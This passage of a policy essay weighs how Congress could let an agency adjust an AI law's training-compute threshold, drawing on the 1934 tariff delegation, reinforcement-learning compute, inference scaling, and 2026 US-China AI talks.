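For either aim, a limit on the speed of change would work better than a limit on its total size. The tariff law of 1955 did something similar by spreading cuts over yearly steps of 5 percent. An AI law could let the agency raise or lower the threshold by up to a factor of five in any 12-month period. This would allow a 125-fold change over three years, but Congress would have time to react after each step.

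### What a training total leaves out

The arithmetic holds only if the law counts the right computation. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent. Since then, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers are increasing the computation for this later stage tenfold every four months. If that computation began at 1 percent of the amount used for pre-training, it would match pre-training within eight months, though Epoch AI doubted that such growth could last much more than a year.

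The FRONTIER Act includes reinforcement learning in its compute total, according to the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives. That is sensible but does not solve the problem, because the new methods also reduce the pre-training a developer needs. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could now get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million. Even if the law counted both stages, the total would fall about ninefold. A model that once needed 2 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 2.2 × 10^25, far below any threshold a 50 percent reduction could set.

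The agency could also change which developers the law covers by changing how it counts compute, even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose a developer splits 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP evenly between pre-training and reinforcement learning. If the agency stopped counting reinforcement learning, the developer's total would drop to 8 × 10^25 and the law would no longer apply. The clause should therefore treat a change in the counting method as a change in the threshold, subject to the same limit.

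Computation at the point of use is harder to include because a developer can't know before training how long its customers will run the model. Adding this computation to the total would remove the early certainty that made training compute attractive to lawmakers. It can make a model below the threshold as capable as those above it, though *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that many techniques stop helping after a point. A model at the level of GPT-4 might make little use of 100,000 times more computation. *Beyond Training* concludes that training thresholds still work as a first screen but need separate rules for computation at use. Paragraph (g) would stop the agency from writing those rules, so Congress would have to.

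### Where tariffs and AI rules differ

The president could adjust thousands of tariff rates one at a time, so a mistake on fur hats did not affect cotton, and officials could learn from one agreement before negotiating the next. An AI law may have only one threshold, so a mistake in setting it affects every developer near it. A single number is much easier for the public to follow, though. In the 1930s a small manufacturer could miss that its product was under negotiation, but no AI company would miss a proposal to move the compute threshold. Legislators also have little to trade when there is only one number, because they can't offer one district a lower threshold in return for a higher one somewhere else.

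The lack of a bargaining partner matters more. Published test results could give an AI agency a reason to choose a particular threshold, as a foreign government's offer gave the president a reason to choose a particular tariff rate. But test results would not stop a new administration from reversing the choice.

Exporters, who gained from trade agreements, became organized defenders of the tariff program. Everyone gains a little from preventing an AI catastrophe, so few people will lobby over a threshold. This makes the three-year term riskier for a safety law than it was for tariffs, because opponents only have to block a renewal. If they succeeded, the existing threshold would remain in force, as under the 1934 act, but it would become increasingly outdated.

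A law can create some defenders. The FRONTIER Act would license private verifiers, whose income would depend on developers being covered, and would let state attorneys general sue over violations. But verifiers would profit from more assessments whether or not the assessments made anyone safer, and a verifier that wanted repeat business might go easy on a developer. The bill tries to prevent such leniency by requiring verifiers to show independence from the AI industry and by revoking the licenses of those that miss serious failures.

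The hardest difference to answer is how easily mistakes can be reversed. If a tariff cut went wrong, the president could end it, and the damage was mostly to money and jobs. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, so anyone can copy them, and no government could verify that every copy was gone. Barnett is writing about a ban on training above a threshold, which is far stricter than a duty to report. But if a reporting threshold were set too high, a model that dangerous could still be released without anyone examining it first.

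A drafter can respond by making it easier to lower the threshold than to raise it. A reduction could take effect at once and expire after 180 days unless the agency completed the normal procedure, while an increase would have to wait until the agency had considered comments. This design is nearly the opposite of the FRONTIER Act's increase-only rule, but it fits Heim and Koessler's view that precautionary measures are acceptable if regulators can remove them later. Sudden reductions would still burden a start-up that had planned around the old threshold, so the temporary duties should be light, such as notification and testing.

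### Tying changes to agreements with other governments

Congress could restore the missing 1934 limit by letting the agency change the threshold only to carry out an agreement in which another government adopted a matching one. The other government would then have a reason to object if the United States backed out. Some American developers might also defend the agreement, because a lower threshold at home would hurt them less if their foreign rivals had to follow the same rules. Their position would be a little like that of exporters after 1934, although a company gains less from having its rivals regulated than from entering a new market.

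Talks between the United States and China in 2026 provide a test. Discussions about AI guardrails earlier in the year ended with nothing signed, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

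Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed roughly $60 billion in tariff reductions, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how that would work.

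None of the reported terms includes a compute threshold. An American agency that needed an agreement with China to change its threshold would therefore have had to leave it at 10^26 all year. The two governments could at least discuss a dollar figure on tariffs.

Checking compliance is also much harder than it was for tariffs. If Sweden had charged an American exporter the old duty, the exporter would have seen it on the bill, whereas no foreign company would see a secret training run. Barnett argues that governments would have to track AI chips and monitor the data centers that hold them, and that military sites would be a particular problem because states may refuse to let inspectors in. Most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centers, which makes monitoring more practical now than it may be later.

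China is probably the hardest partner to start with, though. Hull's first agreement was with Cuba, which already had a special trade relationship with the United States. The EU and South Korea would be easier, since both already have compute thresholds that their executives can change. Officials could first agree on a common method of counting training compute, which would be useful even if the thresholds stayed different.

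Congress could let the agency move the threshold by up to a factor of five a year without an agreement, and further only if another government made the same change. The agency could then correct an outdated threshold without waiting for China or the European Union, and a foreign government would have a reason to defend the larger changes.
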